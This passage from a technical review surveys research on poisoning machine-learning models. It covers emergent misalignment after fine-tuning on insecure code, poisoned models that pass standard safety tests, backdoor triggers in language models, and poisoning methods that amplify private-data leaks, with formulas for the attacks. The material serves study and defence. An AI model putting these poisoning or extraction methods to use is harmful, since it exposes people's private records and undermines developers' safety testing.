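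*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeats the experiment with the right control. It compares copies of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 fine-tuned on insecure code with copies fine-tuned on secure code using the same settings. Each copy answered eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and GPT-4o rated the answers. For all four models, the copies trained on insecure code gave less aligned answers. Two of these models have hundreds of billions of parameters, so the effect isn't confined to small models.

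The broader misalignment may, however, take more training than a poisoner would use. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) finds that during fine-tuning, models master the insecure code before they become more broadly misaligned. Stopping early produced models that wrote insecure code but did not misbehave elsewhere, so a poisoner who wants to stay hidden has good reason to stop there. The training set in these experiments also consisted entirely of insecure examples, whereas a poisoner can usually supply only a small part of the training data.

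Standard tests can also miss the damage. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on insecure code under a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that told them to be malicious. Training with this prompt reduces misalignment in standard tests, apparently because the model associates the bad behaviour with that instruction. But the misalignment returned under some other system prompts, most of which mentioned neither code nor malice. The original model and a copy trained on secure code didn't misbehave under those prompts. A poisoned model could therefore pass a general safety test and still behave badly in a particular company's product.

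These studies measured how models answered ordinary questions, not how often jailbreaks or injected instructions succeeded. A model that volunteers hostile remarks may still refuse to explain how to make a weapon, and being pleasant in ordinary conversation doesn't mean a model will resist a jailbreak. Emergent misalignment makes it plausible that poisoning aimed at one behaviour also weakens refusals, but testing this would require attacking the poisoned models.

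Poison may make a model look safer than it is. Some backdoors make a model refuse harmless requests when the trigger is present. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports that models trained on the *BackdoorLLM* datasets often gave the planted refusal to harmful requests even without the trigger. Such a model would do well in a jailbreak test, partly because of its backdoor. The NEEDLE researchers changed the training data to prevent this, because otherwise they couldn't have told the planted refusals from the model's own.

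*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that refusal backdoors are harder to suppress than other kinds, and suggests this is because they overlap with the parts of the model that handle legitimate refusals and instructions. If so, refusal backdoors are the kind most likely to affect jailbreaks, but the overlap doesn't show whether they make jailbreaking easier or harder.

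As of October 2026, no published study appears to have planted a backdoor for one purpose in a current model and then tested it against unrelated jailbreaks and injections, alongside a copy fine-tuned on the same clean data. The materials for such a study already exist. Betley's secure and insecure datasets form a matched pair, standard collections of jailbreaks are public, and Shao and colleagues' 49 pairings would work for the injections. The model copies in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* would be a good starting point because they include fairly recent models and already have controls.

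## Does poisoning make private training data easier to infer?

A poisoner can make a model leak much more about other people's records. The evidence is better than for jailbreaks because most experiments test the same attack on poisoned and clean models. But nearly all of it concerns poison designed to leak data. In the one direct test of ordinary backdoors, those that worked properly made records slightly harder to identify.

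### A test between two distributions

A model usually has a lower loss on a record it was trained on than on a similar one it wasn't. But the loss on a record varies from one training run to the next, and some records are easy for any model, so a low loss alone is weak evidence that a record was in the training data. A careful attacker therefore trains many "shadow models", half with the record and half without, to get two distributions of the loss on that record. The attacker then measures the target model's loss on the record and works out which distribution is more likely to have produced it.

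Suppose both distributions are normal curves with the same spread, and their means are d standard deviations apart. The attacker sets a threshold that only 0.1% of models trained without the record would pass. This is the false-positive rate, and on a normal curve it puts the threshold 3.09 standard deviations from the mean. The true-positive rate, or the share of models trained with the record that pass, is then

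TPR = 1 − Φ(3.09 − d),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z. If the means are one standard deviation apart, the true-positive rate is about 2%. If they are three apart, it is about 46%.

Many studies instead report the area under the curve (AUC), here the chance that the test ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member. In this example it rises from 0.76 to 0.98. Even with an AUC of 0.76, the attacker would identify only 2% of members at the strict threshold.

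The poison helps the attacker only if it moves the two curves apart. Adding more correct copies of the record pushes them together, because the model then fits the record well whether or not the original was in the data.

### Turning a record into an outlier

Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, instead added copies of the record with a wrong label. For example, the poisoner could submit a picture of a ship several times with the label "frog". A model trained on these copies has little confidence that the picture shows a ship, but its confidence is higher if the correctly labelled original is also in the data. The original has this effect because the poison makes the record an outlier, and outliers change a model more than typical records do.

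To test this on CIFAR-10, the team picked 250 images at random and added between 1 and 16 mislabelled copies of each. They trained 128 models, each on the poison and a random half of the 50,000 original images. Each model in turn served as the target, with the others as its shadow models. For one picture of a ship, clean models gave the correct label at least 99.98% confidence, whether or not they had trained on the picture. With 16 mislabelled copies, confidence in the correct label was between 0.4% and 28.5% for models trained on the original and at most 2.4% for those that weren't.

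The table shows the team's main results without and with poisoning, for images and for Adult, a dataset of personal details.

| Attack | True positives at 0.1% false positives | False positives at 50% true positives |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, chosen images | 7% → 59% | 24% → 0.05% |
| CIFAR-100, chosen images | 22% → 69% | 2.5% → 0.025% |
| CIFAR-10, all of the victim's images | 9% → 16% | 24% → 3% |
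| Adult, a person's gender | 1% → 30% | 39% → 1.2% |

Eight copies of each image were enough to reach the 59%. On the measure used for compounding, that is a gain of 52 percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues describe their gains as one to two orders of magnitude. The size depends on the measure, since true positives rose about eightfold while false positives fell by a factor of 480. The fall in false positives makes the attacker's positive results much more reliable. If half of the tested images are members and the attacker finds half of those members, a positive result is correct about 68% of the time on a clean model and 99.9% of the time on the poisoned model.

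Poisoning increased the risk most for the records that had been safest. For the 5% of images hardest to identify, four mislabelled copies raised the true-positive rate from 0.1% to 43%. For the easiest 5%, the rate was already 73% without poisoning and rose little. People whose records look like everyone else's normally have some protection, which this attack removes.

The poisoner has to know the target record in advance or have a similar image. Using a similar image lowered the attack's true-positive rate by a factor of less than 1.6. The poisoner also has to give every copy of the image the same wrong label. When the team gave each copy a different wrong label, the attack did worse at low false-positive rates than with no poison. Poisoning also reduced the models' accuracy from 92% to 88%, but the team was attacking all 250 targets at once, which took up to 4,000 mislabelled images. An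 attack on 50 targets gave similar results.

Untargeted images leaked no more than before. Even for targeted images, an outsider who doesn't know about the poison would probably gain nothing. The poisoner knows that 20% confidence in "ship" is high enough for this picture to suggest that the model trained on it, while an outsider would take the same score as a sign that it had not. The attack also takes the poisoner less computation. With 16 copies, using one threshold for all targets identified 43% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, without any shadow models. On clean models, the same method did no better than chance.

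In the untargeted version, the poisoner supplies half of the training data, as one of two hospitals training a model together might. The poisoner gives all of its images the same label, which makes most of the victim's images outliers. The leak is smaller than in the targeted version but affects every record the victim contributed. Cryptographic methods that let the two parties train together without showing each other their data don't prevent the leak, because the poisoner follows the protocol and attacks only through the data it supplies.

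In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a person's record and wants the missing part. On the Adult dataset, Tramèr and colleagues added mislabelled copies of both possible versions of each record, one for each gender. Without poison, an existing attack did worse than guessing a person's gender from the other details, so the model seemed to reveal nothing beyond ordinary correlations. With four or more poisoned copies, the team's own attack did better than that guess. Unlike the earlier attack, theirs also used shadow models, so some of the rise in attack success from 1% to 30% may come from the better method rather than the poisoning.

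### Poison that looks natural

Anyone who checks the labels can easily spot mislabelled pictures. *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a less conspicuous kind of poison. Its attacks also target a whole class of images, such as airplanes, so the poisoner doesn't need to know whose records they will later test.

Their attack assumes that the victim takes an existing network that turns images into lists of features, leaves it unchanged, and trains only a small classifier on top. The poisoner starts with a correctly labelled picture x from another class, say a frog, and a picture x_base of an airplane. They then look for the altered frog x′ that minimises

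‖g(x′) − g(x_base)‖,

where g is the network that computes the features, and no pixel value may change by more than 16 levels out of 255. The result still looks like a frog and has the label "frog", but its features resemble an airplane's. To the classifier, it is a mislabelled airplane. The classifier can then separate the real airplanes from the false ones only by learning details of individual pictures, and this exposes which ones it trained on.

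The table shows the AUC for membership inference on CIFAR-10, averaged over attacks on each of the ten classes. Each cell lists the AUC with no poison, mislabelled poison, and natural-looking poison, in that order. In the last column, the victim also trains the feature network.

| Network | Feature network unchanged | Feature network also trained |
|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.64 / 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.57 / 0.92 / 0.58 |
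| InceptionV3 | 0.73 / 0.94 / 0.83 | 0.62 / 0.96 / 0.62 |
| VGG16 | 0.62 / 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.62 / 0.90 / 0.62 |
| ResNet50 | 0.60 / 0.93 / 0.86 | 0.58 / 0.94 / 0.59 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.60 / 0.92 / 0.84 | 0.55 / 0.82 / 0.56 |

The natural-looking poison worked nearly as well as wrongly labeled poison when the feature network stayed fixed, but it hardly worked when the victim trained that network too. Training apparently makes the network represent the altered frog as a frog again, so a victim can defeat this version of the attack without knowing about it.

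The AUC also overstates how well both attacks work against individuals. For ResNet50 with the feature network unchanged, poisoning with wrong labels raised the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate from 1.1% to 7.4%, but natural-looking poison raised it only to 1.7%. Chen and colleagues measured these rates with a simple test that uses no shadow models, and report that poisoning also helped a stronger test.

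The attack used 1,000 poisoned images alongside 10,000 clean ones, but with only 100 mislabelled images, the AUC for ResNet50 still rose from 0.60 to 0.71. The source of the images mattered more than their number. When the poisoner took them from a different dataset, the AUC changed by between −0.02 and 0.07, so this attack needs data much like the victim's.

### Seeing only labels, or asking about the whole dataset

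Many services return an answer without a confidence score, which defeats the simplest use of mislabelled copies. With 16 copies, a model would probably get the ship wrong even if it had trained on the original. With no copies, it would get the ship right whether or not it had trained on the original. The attacker needs to add a number of copies at which the model gets the ship right only if it trained on the original.

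Tramèr and colleagues prove that poisoning can reveal whether an image was in the training data of a very simple classifier, which gives an image the most common label among its k nearest training examples. When k = 5, the poisoner adds four copies of the target image, two with the right label and two with a wrong one, and a slightly altered copy with the wrong label. If the original is in the data, the five nearest examples are the original and its four exact copies, so the classifier gives the right label by three votes to two. If it isn't, the altered copy takes its place and the classifier gives the wrong label. One query therefore shows with certainty whether the original was in the data. *Chameleon*, by Harsh Chaudhari and colleagues (2023), uses what its subtitle calls "adaptive poisoning" on neural networks, which don't allow such exact control.

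In property inference, the attacker tries to learn something about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of a bank's customers who have defaulted on a loan. Saeed Mahloujifar, Esha Ghosh and Melissa Chase showed in *Property Inference from Poisoning* (2022) that poisoning can help with this too. Tramèr and colleagues consider it a weaker goal than theirs because it doesn't identify anyone. It may still matter to a company that regards such figures as trade secrets.

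### Secrets in language models

Tramèr and colleagues also tested whether poison could make a language model reveal a particular secret from its training text. They trained small versions of GPT-2 on about three million tokens of Wikipedia text containing a random six-digit number, then ranked all million possible numbers by how likely the model found them. They measured the leak as

exposure = log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(rank of the true number),

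so each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

Ranking candidate numbers by the model's loss alone gave an exposure of 3.1 bits, because models assign high probability to numbers such as 123456 whatever their training data. Correcting for this with shadow models raised exposure to 7.4 bits. Adding 64 copies of the text that precedes the secret to the training data, each followed by zeros in place of the number, raised it to 9.2 bits. When the poisoner could also choose the preceding text, for example by making the victim fill in a strange template, exposure reached 11.4 bits. The median number of guesses fell from 9,018 to 230. A poisoner who can't control the template gets a much smaller benefit of 1.8 bits, or about 3.5 times fewer guesses.

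*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reports far larger leaks. The poisoner knows the form of a record, such as "SSN number for Alice is", but not the number. The poisoner adds about 100 records with the same beginning and random numbers, arranged so that training makes these numbers less likely. The victim's own data makes the true number more likely, leaving it as the only number to which the model assigns a high probability in that place.

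Ordinary training on a random number would make that number more likely, so the poisoner puts a few odd tokens q in front of each poisoned record. They choose q so that the gradient of the loss for

q + beginning + random number

points in the opposite direction to the gradient for the beginning and number alone. When training lowers the loss on the poisoned record, it then raises the loss on the same number in its normal place. To find q, the poisoner needs a model of the same design as the victim's.

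The team tested this with 100 synthetic secrets in each of nine models with 82 million to 13 billion parameters. After clean training, at most 1% of the secrets had a probability above 50% given their beginnings. After data poisoning, 54% to 76% did in the six smaller models, and 98% to 100% did in the three Llama models. (The paper's summary gives a lower maximum, 86%.) Accuracy on general benchmarks barely changed. The models went through the data 20 times, which encouraged memorisation. The number of poisoned records also mattered. For one secret, 50 had little effect, and 500 or 1,000 worked less well than 100.

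The same team also tested federated learning, in which participants train on their own data and a server averages the resulting models. One of the ten participants was malicious and could change the training procedure on their own machine. The attack exposed 83% to 100% of the secrets held by the other participants, compared with 0% to 7% without it.

Outsiders can use this weakness much more easily than the one that mislabelled copies create. Anyone who types the beginning of Alice's record into the poisoned model may get her number, even if they don't know it was poisoned.

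### Leaks planted before the private data arrives

A poisoner may have no access to the private data at all, and publish a model for others to fine-tune. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered pre-trained models so that they leak what they learn later. The poisoner has a list of records and wants to know which of them the victim will use. For an image model, they train it to do well on ordinary data and badly on the listed records, by minimising

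α × (average loss on ordinary data) − (1 − α) × (average loss on listed records).

If the victim then fine-tunes on one of these records, the loss on that record drops sharply, while the loss on unused records stays high. This worked less well for language models, so the attack instead made the model memorise the records. Fine-tuning on some of them then strengthens the model's memory of those records, while its memory of the rest fades.

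At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 50% of the ImageNet images used to train CLIP, an image model, up from 19% without poisoning. For GPT-Neo, a language model with 125 million parameters, poisoning raised the share from 5% to 87% on personal details from a public privacy dataset. However, each personal record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data, which makes memorisation easier. The rise was smaller, from 2% to 33%, with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small adapter. The fine-tuned GPT-Neo models predicted ordinary text equally well with and without the poison.

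This attack also exposed records that were not on the poisoner's list. For GPT-Neo, the true-positive rate for unlisted records in the same dataset was 66%, compared with 5% for the unpoisoned model. This is the clearest case in this area of poisoning that harmed people the poisoner had not chosen. However, the unlisted records had the same form as the listed ones, and the attack was still meant to cause a leak.

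The comparison with clean models isn't perfect either, because the poisoned models had 3,000 extra training steps, partly on ordinary data. For ClinicalBERT, a model for medical text, these steps lowered the loss on hospital notes from 5.01 to 1.42 before the victim had done anything. Some of ClinicalBERT's rise from 2% to 93% could come from this lower starting loss.

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in a separate paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, edited a model's weights by hand so that fine-tuning writes whole training examples into them. They call the part that does this a data trap. It is a single unit that computes w·x + b for an input x and outputs zero if the result is negative. The poisoner sets w and b so that very few inputs activate it. When an input x̂ does, training changes the weights by

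Δw = −η·s·x̂ and Δb = −η·s,

where η is the learning rate and s is how strongly the loss depends on the unit's output. Dividing Δw by Δb gives x̂, the private example. The difficulty is that later examples could overwrite it. Feng and Tramèr therefore connect the unit to the output so strongly that its first activation usually produces a large error, and correcting this error switches the unit off for the rest of training.

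The researchers recovered recognisable photographs from a vision transformer and nearly complete questions from BERT, a language model. This requires the fine-tuned weights, but they could still determine with certainty whether a chosen record was in the data by only querying a model and seeing its scores. The traps reduced accuracy, and a trap that fails to close can ruin the model, so the published results come from runs in which this didn't happen. The researchers tested only victims who fine-tune all of the weights.

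Another variant, PreCurious, prepares a language model to overfit private data quickly. According to the survey *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2024), PreCurious also makes training appear finished later, so the victim trains for longer and the model memorises more.

### A limit that holds for any data

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect a trained model. A training procedure M has this property, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible models,

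P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

For membership inference, this means the true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ, which is normally tiny. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an ε of 1 limits the true-positive rate to about 0.27%. The inequality has to hold for every D, including one full of mislabelled ships, where the poison is in both datasets and only the target record differs. The guarantee doesn't depend on the starting weights, so it also covers training that starts from a doctored pre-trained model.

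The usual method of differentially private training, DP-SGD, limits the size of each record's gradient and adds random noise to the total. Limiting each record's influence without adding noise isn't enough. When Tramèr and colleagues capped each example's loss, a moderate cap greatly weakened the attack on chosen images but had no effect on the untargeted one. A much stricter cap brought the attack without poisoning close to chance, but poisoning still raised its success up to threefold. The stricter cap also reduced the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%.

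Differential privacy's guarantee also becomes useless when ε is large. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 3,000, so the limit on an attack's true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives is above 100%. Developers have accepted such values because they believed real attacks fall far short of the theoretical limit. Feng and Tramèr built a backdoor that concentrates a target record's whole effect on a few weights, and measured a leak close to that limit. Differential privacy therefore limits how much a model can leak, but poisoning can still increase the leak and may bring it much closer to the limit than in a clean model.

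Al Mamun and colleagues claim to get past differential privacy by testing how sharply a model's loss rises around each candidate number. But the true number ranked first only in runs with so little noise that their table lists ε as infinite, which means there was no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, the extraction was hardly successful. The true number was among the first hundred candidates but scored below the average wrong number.

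A small ε lowers accuracy. When Chen and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifiers with ε of about 3, the AUC under mislabelled poison fell to between 0.53 and 0.54, close to chance. But even without poison, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 70.5%, and the other four networks lost 6 to 15 points. In Al Mamun and colleagues' runs with a small GPT-2, the loss on held-out text was 0.68 with almost no noise and 4.77 at ε = 10.

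An ordinary penalty on large weights reduced accuracy less. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it kept the AUC under poisoning below 0.54 and lowered the clean ResNet50's accuracy by only 2 points. However, it gives no guarantee, and they didn't test it against a poisoner who had prepared for it.

### Do ordinary backdoors leak other people's data?

Every increase described so far came from poison designed to cause it, even where the increase spread to records that nobody had chosen. In *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?*, Goto, Ashizawa and colleagues (2023) tested whether backdoors have the same effect. They trained image classifiers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images plus 250 to 4,000 poisoned ones. They compared four kinds of backdoor with a clean model and with mislabelled copies in the style of *Truth Serum*. One of the backdoors, BadNets, uses a simple stamped pattern, and the other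 three use triggers or internal representations that are harder to notice. The ranges in the results cover the different amounts of poison.

| Model | Accuracy | Backdoor success | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91% | – | 0.60 |
| BadNets | 91% | 94–95% | 0.55–0.57 |
| TaCT | 91% | 80–82% | 0.50–0.52 |
| LIRA | 43–68% | 16–70% | 0.49–0.51 |
| IBD | 71–77% | 12–16% | 0.60–0.64 |
| Mislabelled copies | 85–86% | – | 0.92–0.98 |

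The backdoor attacks BadNets and TaCT, which succeeded without reducing accuracy, made membership inference a little harder. This fits the explanation for mislabelled copies, which Goto and colleagues found turn the target image into an outlier in the network's internal activity. With backdoors, the target stays among the ordinary images. The model can identify triggered images by their trigger, so it can learn the backdoor without treating clean images differently.

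Goto and colleagues conclude that backdoors cannot assist membership inference, but that claim is too strong for a test of one dataset, one network design and 20 models. LIRA and IBD greatly reduced accuracy, so their results are weak evidence about backdoors that an attacker would use. IBD's AUC was slightly above the clean model's, but its backdoor hardly worked. An average such as the AUC could also miss a leak that affects only a few unusual records. The result doesn't extend to language models, for which no comparable test of ordinary backdoors seems to exist.

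*Stealth by Conformity* (2025) argues that membership inference should identify backdoored images more easily than benign ones. That would expose the backdoored images, but it wouldn't show that anyone else's records leak.

Poison can also protect records from this kind of attack, or at least mislead the attacker. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) poisoned language models' training data to make membership tests give wrong answers about chosen texts. Existing tests then did much worse than random guessing. An attacker who knew about the poison could reverse the answers, but anyone else would draw the wrong conclusion about whose text the model had learned from.

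## Does one poisoning help or hinder the next?

A developer who keeps training a model on outside data gives poisoners more than one chance. Two attackers may corrupt the same dataset without knowing about each other, or someone may poison a published model that already contains another attacker's backdoor. The first poisoning can strengthen the second, weaken it or make no difference. Later poisoning can also interfere with an existing backdoor. The evidence in this section concerns models that nobody purified between attacks, since purification may change the answer.

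To measure directly whether one poisoning makes the next more effective, an experiment would have to attack an already poisoned model and a clean one with the same amount of new poison, and few experiments do this.

### Preparing a model for a later batch

One poisoning most clearly strengthens another when a model is continually trained on new data. A recommendation service, for example, may update its model on each new batch of user feedback, while the developer monitors accuracy and stops training if it drops. A poisoner who lowers accuracy a little with every batch will probably be noticed. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021), Tianyu Pang, Xiao Yang and colleagues designed an attack to avoid this. The early poison leaves accuracy almost intact but changes the weights so that a single later poisoned batch ruins the model.

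A training step on one batch changes the loss on other data by about

change in loss ≈ −β × (g_other · g_batch),

where β is the learning rate and each g is a gradient, the direction in the space of weights in which that loss rises fastest. The product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. They usually do, because what a model learns from some photographs helps it with others, and so the loss falls. If they point in opposite directions, the same step makes the model worse. With β = 0.1, a product of 2 lowers the loss by about 0.2, while a product of −20 raises it by about 2.

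An ordinary poisoner can alter only the batch. But both gradients also depend on the weights, which earlier batches can change. The accumulative attack therefore looks for prepared weights θ′ that minimise

g_val(θ′) · g_final(θ′), subject to L_val(θ′) ≤ L_val(θ) + γ.

Here "val" is a held-out sample of ordinary data, "final" is the batch that will do the damage, and θ is the weights without preparation. The constraint keeps the loss on ordinary data within γ of its normal value, so that the developer doesn't notice anything wrong. The attacker may also alter the final batch.

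The attacker can't set the weights directly, so they alter the training data. At each step, they compute the gradient of the unaltered batch and add λ times the gradient of the product above. The first term maintains accuracy, and the second reduces the product. They then change the images slightly so that the altered batch's gradient points in the combined direction.

The team trained an 18-layer network on clean CIFAR-10 photographs for 40 passes through the data before poisoning it. The table compares accuracy before and after a single step on the final batch. In the federated version, the attacker changes the gradients that participants send to the server. In the other version, the attacker changes only the images.

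| What the attacker alters | Preparation | Final batch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | No | Poisoned | 83.38% → 72.07% |
| Gradients | Yes | Clean | 82.09% → 27.66% |
| Images | No | Clean | 83.38% → 84.07% |
| Images | No | Poisoned | 83.38% → 80.85% |
| Images | Yes | Clean | 80.90% → 76.94% |
| Images | Yes | Poisoned, fixed in advance | 81.43% → 77.89% |
| Images | Yes | Poisoned, tuned with the preparation | 80.02% → 71.10% |

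In the federated version, a clean final batch lowered the prepared model's accuracy by 54 points, compared with 11 for an unprepared model. An honest participant's data could therefore set off the collapse. Restoring the weights saved just before that batch would recover the accuracy, but the model would still be vulnerable because those weights had already been prepared.

The size of this gain depends on a cap that the server placed on each gradient. Without a cap, an unprepared attacker could multiply the loss on the poisoned batch by 50 and reduce accuracy to 10.18%, which is chance, so preparation could lower it almost no further. With a cap ten times tighter than the one in the table, the unprepared attack left accuracy at about 83%, while the prepared one still reduced it to 69.54%. Preparation helps an attacker most when the developer already limits how much a single batch can change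 the model.

An attacker who can alter only images gains much less. On the prepared model, a poisoned batch that the attacker had fixed in advance did no more damage than a clean one, and it lowered accuracy by only one point more than the same kind of batch did on an unprepared model. Most of the gain came from tuning the final batch and the preparation together, which two strangers couldn't do. Changing pixel values by up to about 25 levels out of 255, instead of 16, raised the largest fall to 11 points, compared with 3 without preparation. (These figures leave out runs in which the team also raised the momentum of the victim's optimiser from 0.9 to 1.1, a setting that someone who only supplies pictures doesn't control.)

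The attacker also has to see the model's weights at every step and know which batch will come last. Tianyu Pang and colleagues therefore show only that a single attacker with this access and knowledge can deliberately weaken a model. Their experiments don't show that ordinary poison makes a model more sensitive to the next poisoner's batch.

### Several backdoors at once

Separate backdoors usually coexist in the same model. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models of 2 to 3 billion parameters to classify texts, such as reviews as positive or negative. They planted the triggers "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France", which made the models give a wrong label. Each trigger appeared in 150 poisoned examples, about 3% of the training data. They trained some models on one trigger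 and others on all three, then tested them on classification tasks not used in training.

| Model | "James Bond" | "Martin King" | "Paris France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | 89.45% → 88.21% | 90.11% → 90.23% | 91.67% → 91.47% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 98.55% → 98.82% | 95.88% → 96.54% | 94.44% → 94.92% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 89.05% → 89.12% | 90.88% → 92.33% | 91.18% → 90.72% |

Each cell gives the attack success rate for the trigger alone, then together with the other two. The nine changes range from −1.24 to +1.45 percentage points and average +0.13. In this experiment the triggers neither helped nor hindered one another, although the paper's title refers to amplification. Success rates this high could not have risen much, though they could have fallen a lot.

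The amplification comes from a different experiment, with similar triggers. The team trained LLaMA on the original trigger, "James Bond", and on phrases whose numerical representations inside the model are close to that of "James Bond", such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land". They also trained models with more distant phrases. They then tested the models on incomplete and broken-up versions of "James Bond".

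| Text shown to the model | Trained on "James Bond" only | With similar triggers | With distant triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 86.76% | 88.16% | 88.21% |
| "James" | 42.73% | 70.90% | 43.00% |
| "Bond" | 40.76% | 51.81% | 44.81% |
| One token in between | 74.28% | 89.09% | 70.34% |
| 20 tokens in between | 43.72% | 86.43% | 45.73% |

Adding similar triggers to the training data did little to make the complete trigger more effective. But with them, "James" and "Bond" worked almost as well 20 tokens apart as they did together. Qwen gave nearly the same results. The model seems to have learned a general pattern, roughly a short first name followed somewhere by a short second word, whereas training on a single trigger had taught it one particular phrase.

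The models with three triggers were also trained on more poisoned examples, which could account for some of the gain. The distant triggers are a partial control, since they also added poisoned examples but left the figures almost unchanged. A stricter control would use the "James Bond" trigger in all the extra examples.

An attacker gains flexibility, because they can hide the trigger in a longer passage. This flexibility also makes the backdoor easier for outsiders to find by accident and for the developer to notice. Users will probably complain about a review classifier that misclassifies 71% of texts containing the name "James" when its ordinary error rate is about 20%. Two independent attackers are unlikely to choose such similar triggers by chance, though they might if both targeted, say, the names of politicians.

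In both experiments, the models learned all their triggers in one training run. The results therefore apply to attackers who poison the same dataset, and are weaker evidence about what happens when someone poisons a model that already has a backdoor.

### Ten attackers on one dataset

In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) simulated up to ten independent attackers, each using a different published trigger type. These included a single altered pixel, the BadNets pattern, WaNet's warping and the input-aware trigger, which varies from image to image. In the parallel version, each attacker poisoned their own 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The average attack success rate was 97.95% when one network contained all ten backdoors and 97.96% when each network contained only one. Accuracy on clean images was 92.88% with all ten backdoors and averaged 93.11% across the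 single-backdoor networks.

The total share of poison was 10% in both cases, so a lone attacker apparently had ten times as many poisoned images as each of the ten. The tie probably means that 500 images are already enough for nearly any of these triggers and that the lone attacker's other 4,500 make no difference, though it could also mean that the triggers help one another.

Smaller doses leave more room to see an effect. When all ten attackers wanted the same answer, the average success rate across four network designs fell from 98.50% to 82.93% at a dose of 50 images each, and to 33.25% at ten images each. At the smallest dose, the input-aware trigger worked 90.28% of the time and WaNet 5.43%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the individual triggers, not to interference between them. They may well be right, but the comparison with single triggers covers only the large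 dose. Running each trigger alone with ten images would show whether they are.

The attackers' choice of targets also matters. At the large dose, when each attacker had a randomly chosen target, the average fell to 86.40%, and most of the loss came from two triggers. BadNets fell from 100% to 51.61%, and an adversarially altered version of the BadNets pattern fell from 99.75% to 41.76%. Other triggers, such as the input-aware one, stayed above 99%. A plausible explanation is that the network can't reliably tell the two related patterns apart, so one attack succeeds at the other's expense when their targets differ. The resemblance does no harm to either attack when the targets are the same.

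The triggers coexisted less well on larger photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. When all five shared a target, four had average attack success rates of at least 85% across two networks, but the fifth, Trojan, reached only 31.25%.

### Why there is room for more than one

A model can hold several backdoors if it has more flexibility than its real task requires. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turned this idea into a measure they call memorization capacity. It applies to a type of classifier with two possible answers, a correct rule h*, and the inputs that occur in ordinary use. The capacity is the largest number k for which there are k separate sets of unusual inputs, X₁ to X_k, such that the following holds. For every way of assigning one of the two answers to each set, some classifier of this type

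- gives every input in each set the assigned answer, and
- agrees with h* on ordinary inputs (with probability 1).

Memorisation capacity is the number of irrelevant facts a classifier could memorise without making any extra mistakes on normal data. Manoj and Blum prove that if these facts are labels for sets of inputs carrying possible triggers, a capacity of k allows k backdoors at the same time, and a capacity of zero rules out any backdoor of the kind they define.

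Their simplest example is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the results and classifies the input by the sign of the sum. If inputs have d values but ordinary data vary in only s independent directions, the capacity is at least d − s.

Take d = 4 and s = 2. Ordinary inputs have the form (x₁, x₂, 0, 0), with x₁ between −1 and 1, and the correct answer is the sign of x₁. Now consider classifiers that answer with the sign of

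x₁ + a·x₃ + b·x₄.

On ordinary inputs x₃ and x₄ are zero, so a and b can take any value without affecting accuracy. One attacker sets x₃ to 1 to get a positive answer, and another sets x₄ to 1 to get a negative one. With a = 3 and b = −3, the first attacker's inputs score between 2 and 4 and the second's between −4 and −2, so each backdoor always works when used alone. All four combinations of signs for a and b are possible, so the capacity is at least 2, as the formula predicts. An input with both x₃ and x₄ set to 1 scores x₁ + 3 − 3 = x₁ and gets the correct answer.

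Adding a third attacker, who sets x₃ to 0.5, to the same example shows how one poisoning might help or hinder another. If they also want a positive answer, their mark already works without any poison of their own, because it adds 1.5 to the score. If they want a negative answer, they need a to be below −2, while the first attacker needs it to be above 1, so only one can succeed. Triggers in separate directions don't affect each other. This matches the experiments fairly well, including the broader reach of the triggers that resembled "James Bond" and the interference between BadNets and its altered version.

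Independent attackers would rarely collide in this way when there are many spare directions. Manoj and Blum show that, with enough of them, a mark in a random direction works as a trigger even if the attacker doesn't know what the ordinary data look like. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so two such marks would hardly interfere with each other.

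Capacity can also be zero, as in Manoj and Blum's example of linear classifiers whose ordinary data fill the whole space of possible inputs, leaving no unused direction. Large neural networks are presumably far from this limit, but the theory doesn't measure how far. It assumes that training finds a classifier with no errors on its training data, and Manoj and Blum note that their results don't automatically carry over to deep networks.

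### Triggers that overwrite or revive others

In Li and colleagues' sequential version, where attackers take turns poisoning a model, the last attacker has the advantage. The model, a ResNet-18, continues training for ten passes after each new trigger arrives. The single-pixel backdoor worked 91.85% of the time at first, but only 40.95% after the network learned BadNets and 2.48% after it learned Trojan. Almost all the other early triggers weakened as well.

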